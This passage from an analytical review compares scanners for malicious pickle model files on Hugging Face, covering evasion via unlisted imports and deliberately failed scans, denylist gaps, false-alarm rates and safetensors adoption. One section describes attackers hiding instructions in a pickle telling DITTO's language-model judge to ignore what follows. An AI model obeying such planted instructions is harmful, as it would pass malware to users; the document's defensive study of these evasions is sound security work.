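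2. It gives the pickle and settings to all three programs.
3. It checks whether some of them raised an error while others didn't. For the two loaders, it also compares the values left in the machine's stack and memo.

Opcodes that import real functions could have altered the test computer and spoiled later results. The researchers therefore replaced every import with a harmless stand-in, always using the same stand-in for the same name. They ignored differences in error type because Python's developers have never made error types consistent.

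The main run, on Python 3.13.0, lasted a week and produced more than 42 million pickles for which some programs reported an error and others did not. It also produced about 1,500 for which the loaders stored different values. After the researchers removed duplicates, 13 distinct discrepancies remained, all of which had first appeared within six minutes. A second run of 12 hours, which allowed much larger inputs, produced one more.

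Of the 14 disagreements, the C loader differed from the other two in nine, pickletools in four and the Python loader in one. This complicates JFrog's rule, because a scanner can't match both loaders when they disagree. It would do better to flag the file, since ordinary software for saving models is unlikely to produce a pickle that Python's own loaders read differently.

Applegate and Kellas judged four of the 14 disagreements to be security-critical because they could make a scan fail on a file that still loads. They reported these to the bug bounty site huntr, which accepted the report and paid them $750. A researcher who hadn't seen the tool's results spent about 60 hours examining the same programs by hand and also found 14 disagreements. Ten of these matched the tool's, so the two methods found 18 in all.

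The paper's full list marks five of the 18 as having a security impact. The researcher found all five. PickleFuzzer was far faster but missed one, which depended on a very large number. The tool also stopped finding anything new after the first few minutes of a week-long run, which suggests that it finds shallow faults well but deep ones poorly. Applegate and Kellas acknowledge this and propose guiding later versions towards code that the tests have not yet reached.

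PickleFuzzer would not have found the nullifAI problem. It makes only well-formed pickles, and it tests them bare, so it can't detect differences in how programs unpack archives. Applegate and Kellas cite the nullifAI models as a real case of the danger they study, but Python's loaders also stopped with an error on those damaged pickles, after the malicious code had run. With the disagreements that PickleFuzzer looks for, a malicious model can load without any error, so the victim has no reason to be suspicious.

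In one demonstration, picklescan printed an error for a malicious test file, then a summary showing zero scanned files, infected files and dangerous imports. Both loaders ran the file's command normally. The researchers ran this test some months after Hugging Face had improved picklescan's handling of broken pickles. The improvement could not have helped, because pickletools stopped before it reached the dangerous import, so picklescan had no earlier findings to keep.

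Python's developers had fixed six of the tool's 14 disagreements when the paper appeared, including four of the five with a security impact. They declined to change some of the others, which they didn't think were worth the extra checks. Because pickletools is part of Python, a company that keeps picklescan up to date but runs it on an old version of Python may still have the flaws.

### What should happen when a scan fails?

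No scanner will read every file correctly, so it matters what a system does when a scan fails. A system fails open if it lets the file through and fails closed if it holds the file back. The vulnerability record for the checksum flaw describes a file "incorrectly considered safe", but picklescan had returned an error. The file would be considered safe only if a person or program treated that error as a clean result.

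That is dangerous because an attacker can make a scan fail on purpose. Suppose a hub has a million harmless pickle files and 100 malicious ones, and one in a thousand harmless files fails to scan by accident. If half of the attackers deliberately make their files unreadable, scans will fail on 1,000 harmless files and 50 malicious ones. A file whose scan failed is then nearly 500 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random. These numbers are invented, but any attacker who deliberately makes a scan fail shifts the odds in the same direction. A longer denylist doesn't help, because the scanner never applies it to these files.

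JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. Picklescan makes this possible by returning a separate exit code for failed scans, although its printed summary of zeros is easy to misread. The developers of ModelAudit, a scanner for many model formats, have also released a newer tool. PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* explains that this tool reports separately whether the scan finished and what it found. The verdict is "clean" only if the scan was complete and found nothing. If the scan runs out of time or the file breaks off early, the verdict is "unknown" unless the tool has already found something wrong.

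Blocking files whose scans fail can also block harmless files that happen to be malformed. The record for the checksum flaw links to a public text-search model from the company Jina AI as an example of a failing scan on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that the model is malicious. Its publisher could probably correct the checksums by saving the file again, but an abandoned model would stay blocked.

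According to Qin and colleagues' results, if Hugging Face had blocked every file without a valid scan result, it would have withheld one in eight of the 10,125 files in popular repositories that might have contained a pickle. Nearly half of the withheld files didn't need pickle, and the researchers found nothing malicious in the rest.

A hub could avoid most of that disruption to publishers by retrying missing scans before blocking any files. When the researchers ran picklescan themselves on the unlabelled pickle files, it failed on only about 11, or roughly one in 870 of all the pickle files they had identified.

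If a hub blocks files that fail to scan, the number of harmless files it blocks also depends on the scanner. On the researchers' benchmark of 1,051 harmless and malicious pickle files, picklescan failed to scan 18. The reported figures imply that 11 of these were harmless and the other seven were attacks that earlier researchers had built to evade scanners. Blocking all 18 would have stopped the seven attacks, along with about 1% of the harmless files. With ModelScan, which failed on 218 files, the same policy would have blocked more than a fifth of the harmless ones. The benchmark contains far more evasive attacks than a real hub would, so it gives a better estimate of how many harmless files would be blocked than of how many attacks would be stopped.

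A hub unwilling to block these files could at least label them "scan failed", so that visitors could tell them from files still waiting for a scan. The label would put almost no burden on publishers.

Failing closed would have stopped files that used four of the five flaws in the table above. The exception is CVE-2025-1889, in which picklescan skipped one of the pickles but finished without an error, so nothing would have triggered a block. To prevent such misses, a scanner has to find exactly the pickles that the framework will load. Some newer tools attempt this by using the framework's own loader.

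## How often are the scanners wrong, and how far can they be improved?

Published tests of pickle scanners disagree. ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, flagged about 5% of harmless files in one test and all of them in another. The testers used different files and different rules for what counts as an alarm, and none reports using a random sample of a hub's files. A false alarm rate or miss rate from these tests therefore means little unless the reader knows which files were tested.

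### Four tools on the same 336 files

Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless files and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious files, 82 came from the two academic searches of 2024, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. To find harmless files, they reviewed 400 popular pickle models and picked out 16 libraries that define their own kinds of model. They then collected models that were made with those libraries and had at least 100 downloads a month.

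The researchers tested two scanners and two restricted loaders. ModelScan checks imports against a denylist without loading the file, while ModelTracer loads the model in isolation and monitors what the model does. The loaders were PyTorch's weights-only mode and PickleBall, which the researchers had designed. Loaders don't raise alarms, so the researchers counted any harmless file a loader refused as a false alarm.

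| Tool | Harmless files flagged or refused | False alarm rate | Malicious files missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 of 252 | 6.3% | 9 of 84 | 10.7% |
| ModelTracer | 0 of 252 | 0% | 40 of 84 | 47.6% |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 95 of 252 | 37.7% | 0 of 84 | 0% |
| PickleBall | 51 of 252 | 20.2% | 0 of 84 | 0% |

Five of the nine files that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its denylist. Three more fetched their harmful content only during loading, so it wasn't in the part of the file that ModelScan read. The last file had its harmful code after the first STOP opcode, where ModelScan stops reading. Python stops there too, so that file would have done nothing without a second malicious file to trigger it.

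ModelTracer missed far more because it raises an alarm only when a model starts a program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. It does not flag a model that only reads or overwrites private files. The miss rate may overstate the danger, since Ali and Case later found that 28 of the 84 files do no harm when loaded, and some of the 40 misses may be among them.

The 37.7% refusal rate for weights-only mode depends on the mix of libraries in the sample. All 95 refused files came from four libraries: flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO. The mode loaded every file from the other 12 libraries. One generation of YOLO supplied 51 of the 252 harmless files, so a sample with fewer YOLO models would have produced a much lower rate. In the researchers' broader survey, the rate was 15.4% of repositories.

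### Picklescan and Fickling

That test left out picklescan. Qin and colleagues tested it in 2026 on 706 harmless files from popular repositories. These were 685 pickle files for which the hub had no valid scan result and 21 it had labelled "unsafe". The researchers read the opcodes of all 706 and found nothing malicious, so all 21 "unsafe" labels were false alarms.

Picklescan flagged 177 of the 697 files the study counts as scanned, or 25.4%. Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, flagged 99.6%. ModelScan flagged 4.2%, but it failed to scan about 30% of the files.

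The sample was odd because it contained every file that the hub had labelled "unsafe" and none of the 8,838 that it had labelled "safe" or "caution". But leaving out the 21 "unsafe" files lowers picklescan's rate only to 22.8%, so they aren't the main reason the rate is so high.

A more likely reason is that Qin and colleagues counted unlisted imports as alarms. They credit picklescan with detecting two of their own attacks, which hide the function they use, but it flagged those files only because of an unlisted import. This matters a lot because the hub's "caution" label, which such imports probably produce, is far more common than "unsafe".

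The same rule helps explain why picklescan missed no attacks in the files it managed to scan. If every unfamiliar import raises an alarm, an attack that uses an unlisted function counts as caught. A user who acts only on "dangerous" findings would have a false alarm rate well below 25.4%, but would also miss some attacks.

Fickling's 99.6% is due more to its default settings than to the tool itself. Fickling translates a pickle's opcodes back into Python code without running them, then checks the imports against an allowlist. By default, that list contains only a few of Python's built-in types, such as sets and booleans. Nearly all real models import something from PyTorch or NumPy, so they fail.

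Trail of Bits built a longer allowlist for machine learning by examining 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories and adding the imports it considered harmless. In the firm's own test, Fickling with this list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. With the shorter list, Fickling flags nearly all clean files.

The firm's test was rather easy, though. Its engineers made the malicious files by inserting attack code into clean files from Hugging Face, which was also the source of the files used to build the allowlist. The result shows that one allowlist can cover most popular models, but it is weaker evidence about unusual models, which are the most likely to need an unlisted import.

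### Did the hub miss 62% of malicious models?

A much larger figure comes from Casey and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that Hugging Face's scanner had failed to flag 8,329 of 13,466 files, or 62%. The 13,466 were all the files in formats that the researchers consider unsafe, whether or not they were malicious, so 62% isn't the share of malicious files that the scanner missed.

| Format | Files not flagged |
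|---|---|
| PyTorch | 3,160 |
| NumPy | 2,357 |
| ONNX | 1,919 |
| HDF5, used by Keras | 581 |
| Plain pickle | 301 |
| Other | 11 |

A pickle scanner isn't meant to check the NumPy, ONNX and HDF5 files. The 3,160 PyTorch files matter more because most PyTorch files contain a pickle. But the researchers counted a file as flagged if the hub marked its imports in any color, including the grey or yellow it gives to ordinary PyTorch functions. An unmarked file could be one the hub hadn't scanned, which would be a gap in coverage but not necessarily a missed attack.

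The same study also found 14 malicious models, but the researchers checked the hub's response to only one of them. The hub had flagged that model, so it doesn't count as a miss, though the researchers fairly criticized the flag for not showing what the code did.

### What false alarms mean when malware is rare

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 pickle files, of which 10 are malicious. That rate is invented, but it is close to the one in 7,800 repositories that Zhao and colleagues classed as malicious. Suppose also that the scanner catches all 10 and flags 25.4% of the harmless files, which was picklescan's false positive rate in Qin and colleagues' test.

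The scanner wrongly flags 25.4% of the 99,990 harmless files, or about 25,400. With the 10 malicious files, that makes about 25,410 flagged files, of which only one in every 2,541 is malicious. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each, finding the 10 would take more than 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

The hub's "unsafe" label is much rarer. It appeared on 21 of the 8,859 popular files with a scan result, and all 21 were harmless. If the other files were harmless too, the false alarm rate was 0.24%.

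| What counts as an alarm | False alarm rate | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files flagged | Files to review for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any import not known to be safe | 25.4% | about 25,400 | 10 | about 2,541 |
| The hub's "unsafe" label | 0.24% | about 240 | at most 10 | at least 25 |

With the "unsafe" label, the same reviewer would finish in about 20 hours, but about 96% of the flagged files would still be harmless. That is close to JFrog's figure for the hub's "unsafe" models, though partly by luck, because the number of malicious files in the example is invented.

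The table uses "at most" because nobody has measured how many malicious files the "unsafe" label misses. An attack that uses an unlisted function would probably get a "caution" label. If five of the 10 malicious files were of that kind, a reviewer who checked only "unsafe" files would find only the other five.

The results also depend on how common malware is. At the rate Casey and colleagues found, about 108 of every 100,000 files would be malicious. A reviewer checking every unlisted import would then find one malicious file for every 236 flagged. That is much better than one in 2,541, but malicious files would still be too rare to keep most people alert.

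Liu and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which users who see repeated false alarms stop reading the list of imports. They add that careful readers may not do much better, since many functions that can run code have ordinary-sounding names.

### Why a denylist stays incomplete

A hub could reduce false alarms by acting only on imports in the denylist. This works only if the denylist covers nearly every dangerous function, and there is good evidence that it can't.

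Because of a flaw, CVE-2025-10157, picklescan could underrate dangerous imports even when the parent module was on its list. The scanner compared only exact names, so its entry for asyncio didn't cover the modules inside asyncio. According to JFrog's *PickleScan Unsafe Globals Check Bypass via Submodule Imports* (2025), picklescan labeled imports from those modules "suspicious" when it should have labeled them "dangerous". JFrog rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the maintainers fixed it in version 0.0.31.

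JFrog describes such a file as "incorrectly deemed safe", which isn't quite what picklescan reported. But the grade mattered, because a "dangerous" import would have put the file among the hub's few "unsafe" ones, while a "suspicious" import would have left it among thousands of harmless files labelled "caution".

Liu and colleagues measured how much a denylist leaves out. They searched Python's standard library and three popular libraries for functions that an attacker could misuse in a pickle, and found 133. They then tested picklescan, Hugging Face's installation of it, ModelScan and Protect AI's online scanner. Protect AI's scanner did best but missed 89% of the functions, and the other three missed nearly all of them.

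The researchers also counted 22 paths through which five machine-learning frameworks can load a pickle inside a model file. On 19 of these paths, all four scanners failed to detect a malicious pickle. Every test file openly used one of the best-known functions for running commands, so a longer denylist would not have helped. More than a year later, Qin and colleagues recreated seven of the files, and the latest versions of picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling couldn't scan any of them.

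The 89% comes from a search for functions that scanners would overlook, so it doesn't measure how much of the malware on the hub they miss. Most of the malicious models found on Hugging Face used obvious functions such as exec. ModelScan missed about one in ten of the malicious files that Kellas and colleagues collected, but nearly everything that Liu and colleagues devised. A denylist can therefore be quite effective against careless attackers but nearly useless against attackers who test their files against it first. Anyone can run such tests, because picklescan and ModelScan are free to download.

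Protect AI accepted some of the reports, updated its scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. But each update covers only the functions that somebody has reported. Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* describes the usual sequence. Checkmarx's researchers reported an unlisted function in Python's standard library, and picklescan's author promptly added it to the list. ModelScan's developers then copied the change. The Checkmarx researchers soon found another function in the standard library, and then one in PyTorch.

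Picklescan's denylist still had gaps in 2026. Corgea lists standard Python modules that no version up to 1.0.3, released that February, had blocked. OSV describes a worse gap in the same version. The denylist omitted a function that can fetch any other function by name, so an attacker could use it to bypass the entire list.

### Denylists against allowlists

JFrog, which found CVE-2025-10157, still defends denylists. It admits that they can't anticipate new kinds of attack, but argues that a strict allowlist slows development and makes teams miss deadlines, so developers eventually bypass the check or turn it off. JFrog believes that a denylist maintained by a dedicated research team "strikes the right balance between security and development efficiency".

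Trail of Bits argues that no team can maintain a complete denylist, since it would have to cover virtually every Python library in existence. An allowlist only has to cover what models need, and most popular models need the same few imports. The firm considers an import safe if it meets four conditions:

- It can't run code or cause other code to run.
- It can't read or change the attributes or items of an object.
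- It can't import anything else or get hold of objects that Python has already loaded.
- It can't start loading another pickle or similar file.

According to Trail of Bits, a pickle that contains only such imports can't carry an attack.

JFrog's warning about developers turning off protection is well founded. Liu and colleagues report that Nvidia's NeMo, a toolkit for building speech and language models, turns off PyTorch's weights-only mode, as flair does. The mode had a zero miss rate in a test, but that doesn't help users when the mode is off.

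But the problem may be smaller than JFrog suggests. In Kellas and colleagues' survey of popular repositories, only 36 imports caused all of weights-only mode's refusals. Someone could review those in a few days. Liu and colleagues found nearly four times as many dangerous functions in the standard library and three other libraries alone. These numbers favor Trail of Bits' argument, at least for popular models.

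JFrog's position also works better for JFrog's customers than for everyone else. The company can update its own scanner as soon as its researchers find a dangerous function. Users of picklescan had to wait more than two months for the fix to CVE-2025-10157 and then install it.

An allowlist works only if the software applies it correctly. Halo Security's *Trail of Bits Fickling Analysis Bypass Allows Unsafe Imports* (2026) describes a flaw in Fickling in which one stage of the analysis interfered with another and stopped an important allowlist check from working. Fickling also uses a denylist in part of its analysis. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records that Fickling rated some dangerous files "likely safe" until version 0.1.6, because the denylist lacked a standard module that can start programs.

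Neither allowlists nor denylists handle getattr well, because attackers can exploit it but blocking it also blocks harmless YOLO models. Checkmarx concludes that denylists don't work and that safe allowlists are too inflexible for these models, and recommends avoiding pickle altogether.

### An allowlist for each library

PickleBall is an attempt to make allowlists less rigid. Kellas and colleagues reasoned that a flair model should need only what flair's own code uses, so each library can have a separate list. PickleBall works in three steps:

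1. It reads the library's source code, starting from the class that defines the model, and works out what kinds of object the model can contain.
2. It makes two lists, one of imports that the file may fetch and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. For YOLO's newer generation, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries.
3. It loads the model under those rules. If the file fetches something that isn't listed, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in its place and stops with an error only if the program later tries to use it.

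Making the lists takes a median of 14 seconds per library, and someone has to repeat it only when the library changes. Loading typically takes less than 2% longer.

PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, compared with 157 for weights-only mode, and blocked all 84 malicious ones. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, while weights-only mode loaded none. It did much worse with YOLO, where it rejected 44 of 63 models. Most of these failed because the files and the library used different names for the same class.

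PickleBall has some limitations. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze it. An attacker might also find a harmful way to combine functions that the lists permit, though the researchers knew of no such attack. Finally, PickleBall works only if the library that made a model is known, which is easy for a user about to load the model to determine but harder for a hub that scans every upload.

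### A classifier that ignores names

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a very different scanner, which ignores the names of imports. It counts how often each opcode appears in a file and divides by the total number of opcodes, so a file becomes a short list of percentages. A standard machine-learning program then learns which patterns of percentages are typical of malicious files.

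They trained and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face. They had classified 648 of these as harmless and 79 as malicious by translating each pickle into Python code and reading it. The best version missed 12.5% of the malicious files it was tested on and flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. It also detected all nine evasive files the researchers had recreated from Liu and colleagues' work.

The trained classifier did much worse on files from another source. On Kellas and colleagues' collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones, a worse false-alarm rate than weights-only mode's. In the same comparison, picklescan caught 97% of the malicious files and flagged only about 7% of the harmless ones.

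Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless present this as a success, based on the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect scanner scores 100%. They report 81% for their classifier and 76% for PickleBall, but applying the usual formula to the classifier's error rates gives a score below 60%. Even on the reported figures, picklescan scored higher than both, at 87%.

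Some of their other results are hard to believe. They report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in Kellas and colleagues' collection, but Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 6.3%. Picklescan's false alarm rate was 7% on that collection and 100% on the researchers' own files. They counted as a detection any issue that ModelScan listed, so they may have misread its output, though they don't explain the difference.

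The approach also has a weakness that better training data might not fix. A large model can have many thousands of opcodes, and an attack may need only a handful, which hardly changes the percentages. An attacker could add harmless opcodes to hide even that change. Ohayon and colleagues leave such manipulation for later research. Their classifier might be useful as an extra check on files that other scanners can't read, but it isn't ready to replace a list of imports.

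### DITTO, which looks at how a file uses its imports

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to examine what a file does with each import, so it should be able to tell a harmless use of getattr from an attack. It works in four steps:

1. **Open the file with the framework's own loader.** For a PyTorch file, DITTO calls PyTorch's loading function and steps in just before the pickle machine starts. PyTorch has already found and unpacked the pickle by then, so DITTO reads the same data that PyTorch would run.
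2. **Simulate the opcodes.** DITTO carries out the harmless ones, such as building a list. When an opcode would import an unlisted function, call it or alter an object with it, DITTO only records the step and puts a placeholder on the stack. If a later opcode uses that placeholder, DITTO records the connection.
3. **Discard routine steps.** DITTO keeps the steps that involve an import outside PyTorch's weights-only allowlist, along with any earlier steps they depend on. The allowlist only decides what needs a closer look, and an unlisted import isn't treated as an alarm.
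4. **Ask a language model for a verdict.** The model receives the remaining steps and an instruction that a harmless file should do nothing except load its structure and weights. It describes how the file uses each import, then answers "likely benign" or "likely malicious" and gives its reasons.

For one malicious model, the simulation recorded 258 operations, and DITTO kept two: the import of eval, and its use on text supplied by the attacker. On average, the third step removes nearly 90% of the text the language model would otherwise have to read. When the researchers skipped this step, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and DITTO couldn't finish analyzing eight files.

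The researchers tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They combined the files from their earlier test with Kellas and colleagues' collection, after moving one supposedly malicious file to the harmless group. The miss rates cover only scanned files, so the next column adds the malicious files that the scanner couldn't read, a number inferred from the reported rates.

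| Scanner | Files scanned | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Malicious files missed or not scanned | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 of 1,051 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 16 of 92 | 0.16 |
| Picklescan | 1,033 of 1,051 | 28.7% | 0% | 7 of 92 | 0.21 |
| Fickling, default allowlist | 1,039 of 1,051 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 10 of 92 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 of 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0 of 92 | 4.2 |

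Speed is unlikely to stop a hub from using DITTO. It is about 20 times slower than picklescan, and the language model accounts for 96% of its running time, but scanning 100,000 files would take about five days on the researchers' single laptop, which used a language model running elsewhere.

DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, the language model described the file's behavior as harmless but still labeled the file malicious. In the other 13, it had too little information for a confident verdict and labeled the file malicious as a precaution. The contradictory verdicts should be fairly easy to reduce, for example by querying the model again whenever its explanation doesn't match its verdict.

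DITTO's accuracy depended heavily on the language model it used. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. With GPT-4.1-nano, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were obvious demonstrations that did something like print a message. The test counted these files as malicious, but GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts were understandable, since printing a message does no damage. A hub would have to decide whether to warn people about such files.

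### How far to trust DITTO's results

DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the test, but it could still miss other attacks. A scanner that missed 3% of attacks would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92 files, even if they were a random sample of all malicious pickles. They weren't a random sample. Most came from searches in 2024 and used well-known functions. The researchers built the nine hardest ones, seven of them from Liu and colleagues' instructions. DITTO's designers designed it to catch those attacks.

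Attackers will also adapt to a scanner that uses a language model. A pickle can contain any text, including instructions for the model to ignore what follows. The researchers hid an attack with such instructions among more than 800 recorded steps, and DITTO still identified the attack. This is encouraging, but the test was preliminary and run by the tool's developers, who acknowledge that more sophisticated instructions might succeed.

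DITTO's third step relies on PyTorch's allowlist being safe. Qin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody had found an attack that uses only imports on that list. However, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) had reported in July that newer attacks also defeated PyTorch's restricted loader.

Most of DITTO's alerts would also be false, because malware is rare. With a false alarm rate of 0.7%, it would flag about 700 harmless files in the example of 100,000, compared with picklescan's 25,400. It would also flag the 10 malicious files, so reviewers would see about 70 false alarms for every real one. For each flagged file, they would have a short explanation and a few relevant steps to read.

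A hub could save time by running picklescan first and using DITTO only for files that picklescan flags or can't read. In the example, DITTO would examine about a quarter of the files, which would take roughly 30 hours. But Hugging Face shows the most severe verdict, so it would benefit from DITTO's greater accuracy only if it let DITTO overrule the other scanners.

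## Did scanning give false reassurance and slow the move to safetensors?

Even an accurate scanner could do harm if it made people content to keep using pickle. The charge against Hugging Face's scanning is that users who saw no warning on a file assumed it was safe, which gave publishers little reason to convert to safetensors. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* warns that scan results can create "a false sense of security", which supports the first part of the charge. Judging the second part requires knowing how fast publishers have moved to safetensors.

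### How far the move has gone

Kellas and colleagues measured the formats in popular repositories, meaning those with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. The last measurement covered 16,661 repositories. Of these, 44.9% contained pickle and 21% contained only pickle. (The researchers also give a count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27%, so the true share may be a little higher.)

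Repositories containing pickle files were downloaded 2.1 billion times a month, and the number was still rising. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and a little over 400 million came from repositories that offered only pickle.

The 2.1 billion figure counts downloads of repositories, not files, although it is often taken as a measure of pickle use. If a repository has both formats, downloading only the safetensors file still adds to the total. Hugging Face's transformers library loads safetensors by default when both are available, so many of the 1.7 billion downloads from such repositories probably involved no pickle. The number that did involve one could be anywhere from about 400 million to 2.1 billion.

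The pickle in a mixed repository may not contain the model, either. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of the large language models Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with a pickle file that held only training settings. According to Ohayon and colleagues, the transformers library writes such a file automatically. It can carry an attack as easily as any other pickle. But its presence doesn't mean that the publisher has rejected safetensors, and some publishers may not know that the file is a pickle.

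More recent figures are much lower. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 1, 2025 and June 30, 2026, and found pickle in 929 of them (9.3%).

The 45% and 9% figures cover different sets of models, so they don't show that pickle's share fell that far in a year. Kellas and colleagues measured all popular models on the hub, including those older than safetensors, while Qin and colleagues measured only new ones. Suppose a hub has 10,000 popular models, half of them with pickle files, and gains 3,000 more each year, of which 10% have pickle files. After one year, 5,300 of its 13,000 models contain pickle, or 41%. After three years the share is still 31%, although nearly every new publisher has avoided pickle throughout.

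The teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions. Qin and colleagues started with a longer list of extensions, accepted any file for which the hub had a valid pickle scan result, and tested the rest, ruling out 580 files. Excluding those files explains little of the gap, because counting them would have raised the share only to about 15%, even if each had been in a different repository with no other pickle.

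Counting files gives yet another result. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face in two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Their figure includes unpopular repositories, such as students' experiments, and one repository can hold many pickle files. The 929 repositories that Qin and colleagues found held 9,544 pickle files, about ten each.

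| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | Popular repositories of any age, March 2025 | 44.9% contained pickle, 21% only pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | Popular repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contained pickle |
| Ohayon and colleagues | Files uploaded to all repositories in two quarters | 1.3 million pickle, 0.9 million safetensors |

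These figures suggest that most publishers of popular new models have stopped using pickle, though some chose GGUF or another format over safetensors. Older models and the many uploads that few people download have changed much more slowly.

### How older models got their safetensors files

In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined the histories of 1,032 repositories that were created before safetensors came out in September 2022 and last modified in 2024. They identified the format of every model file from its contents.

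The first safetensors files appeared in these repositories six days after the format's release, when one of its developers added them to two well-known language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Ordinary publishers took longer to adopt the format. Use of safetensors began to grow in 2023, mostly in place of PyTorch's pickle-based format, which was still the most common in every year up to 2024.

Very few publishers made the safetensors files themselves. The researchers found 418 changes that added one, and in 95.7% of these the publisher accepted a file from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Anyone can give this tool the address of a public repository. It converts the PyTorch file and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept, reject or ignore.

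The study's figures imply that about 400 of the 1,032 repositories (39%) had accepted a converted file by August 2024. The share among all older models was probably lower, because the sample left out repositories that nobody had changed since 2023, and accepting a conversion in 2024 was a change that could bring a repository into the sample.

The conversions were also clustered, with 131 on March 27, 2024. A month earlier, the security company HiddenLayer had shown how an attacker could hijack the conversion service. The researchers suspect that a repaired version of the tool caused the spike, though they found no firm evidence. The spike looks more like somebody working through a list of models than 131 publishers independently deciding to convert.

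Of the repositories that accepted a conversion, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files, so they would still count among the 44.9% that contain pickle. Casey and colleagues advise publishers to delete the old files. A downloader might load one by mistake, and if the publisher updates only one of the two files, people using the other will get different results.

Across the hub, the tool had sent 43,596 pull requests to 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of them and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face's own staff had 93% of their requests accepted. An open request isn't necessarily a refusal, because strangers can send requests to repositories whose owners left long ago.

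The researchers read just over 400 forum posts and pull requests to find out what developers thought of safetensors. They also looked for discussions under the tool's own pull requests, but only 27 of those had comments from two or more people. Developers mainly wanted to know whether the converted file would work. Some reported files that were corrupted or wouldn't load, or models that performed worse after conversion. One found that the converted file behaved like the original model instead of the refined version. These individual complaints don't establish that safetensors changes a model's weights, but they explain why a careful owner might hesitate to convert.

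Security came up less than one might expect. When one developer questioned the point of safetensors, Hugging Face staff described what an attacker could do with a pickle file. Another developer replied that faster loading mattered more than the "precaution". Casey and colleagues conclude that developers are willing to adopt secure formats, but this seems too optimistic because most of them didn't respond to the tool's requests.

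### Do people trust a clean scan?

The most direct evidence on reassurance comes from a survey in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. The Milan researchers recruited 62 people through social media and direct contact, without telling them that the survey was about security. Of the 53 who had loaded or shared models, 39 (73.6%) said that using a hub with a built-in scanner, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

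The survey covered only 53 people, who weren't chosen at random. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%. It is still fairly safe to say that scanning reassures many people, but it is harder to say whether the reassurance is false. Scanners do catch openly malicious files, so users have reason to feel somewhat safer. They are misled only if they think a scan rules out more than it does, and the researchers didn't ask respondents how much risk they thought remained.

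Another part of the survey bears more directly on this question. Participants rated their comfort with two pieces of code that loaded a Keras model and differed only in whether Keras's "safe mode" was off or on. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with it off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about the model running code fell from 44 to 8. Yet the researchers had found several ways to run code with safe mode on. Google's security team told them not to rely on the mode for that level of protection and conceded that "safe_mode" was "maybe a poor name".

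Average comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0 with PyTorch's weights-only mode, whose name doesn't promise safety. The name may not fully explain the small rise, because the researchers also told participants they would have to get the model's code separately. Still, the results suggest that people put a good deal of trust in the word "safe".

Hugging Face labels files that pass its scans "safe", so users see an explicit assurance rather than just the absence of a warning. It gave this label even to the malicious Skops files that none of its scanners could read. The criticism that Hugging Face gave false reassurance is therefore justified, whether or not the label slowed the move to safetensors.

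The survey also contains evidence against the claim that scanning gave false reassurance. The first PyTorch example had all protection turned off and didn't mention a scan, yet only 28 of the 53 participants worried that the model might run code, even though the group had experience with shared models. People like the rest would probably have kept loading pickle files with as little worry on a hub with no scanning.

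Some organizations may rely on the label more formally, because Cloudsmith's sample policy lets them refuse any model without a "safe" result. The policy sensibly excludes models whose scans are incomplete, but it allows every pickle file labeled "safe", so a company could adopt it without ever deciding whether to allow pickle.

Cloudsmith doesn't recommend relying on the label alone. It advises companies to prefer safetensors and offers a second policy that blocks files by extension, including .pkl, .pt and .bin. That policy is rather broad, since it also blocks GGUF files. The two sample policies show that a company can easily turn the hub's label into an admission rule, but Cloudsmith doesn't report how many have done so.

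### Did reassurance weaken the pressure to convert?

Publishers decide which formats to offer, so false reassurance from scan labels could have slowed the move to safetensors only if it led downloaders to demand the format less or made publishers themselves complacent.

The move to safetensors stalled mainly because owners didn't respond to the many requests to convert their models. The conversion tool's 43,596 pull requests all came while Hugging Face was scanning pickle files. Some were from Hugging Face staff or from owners converting their own models, but outsiders could and did request conversions too.

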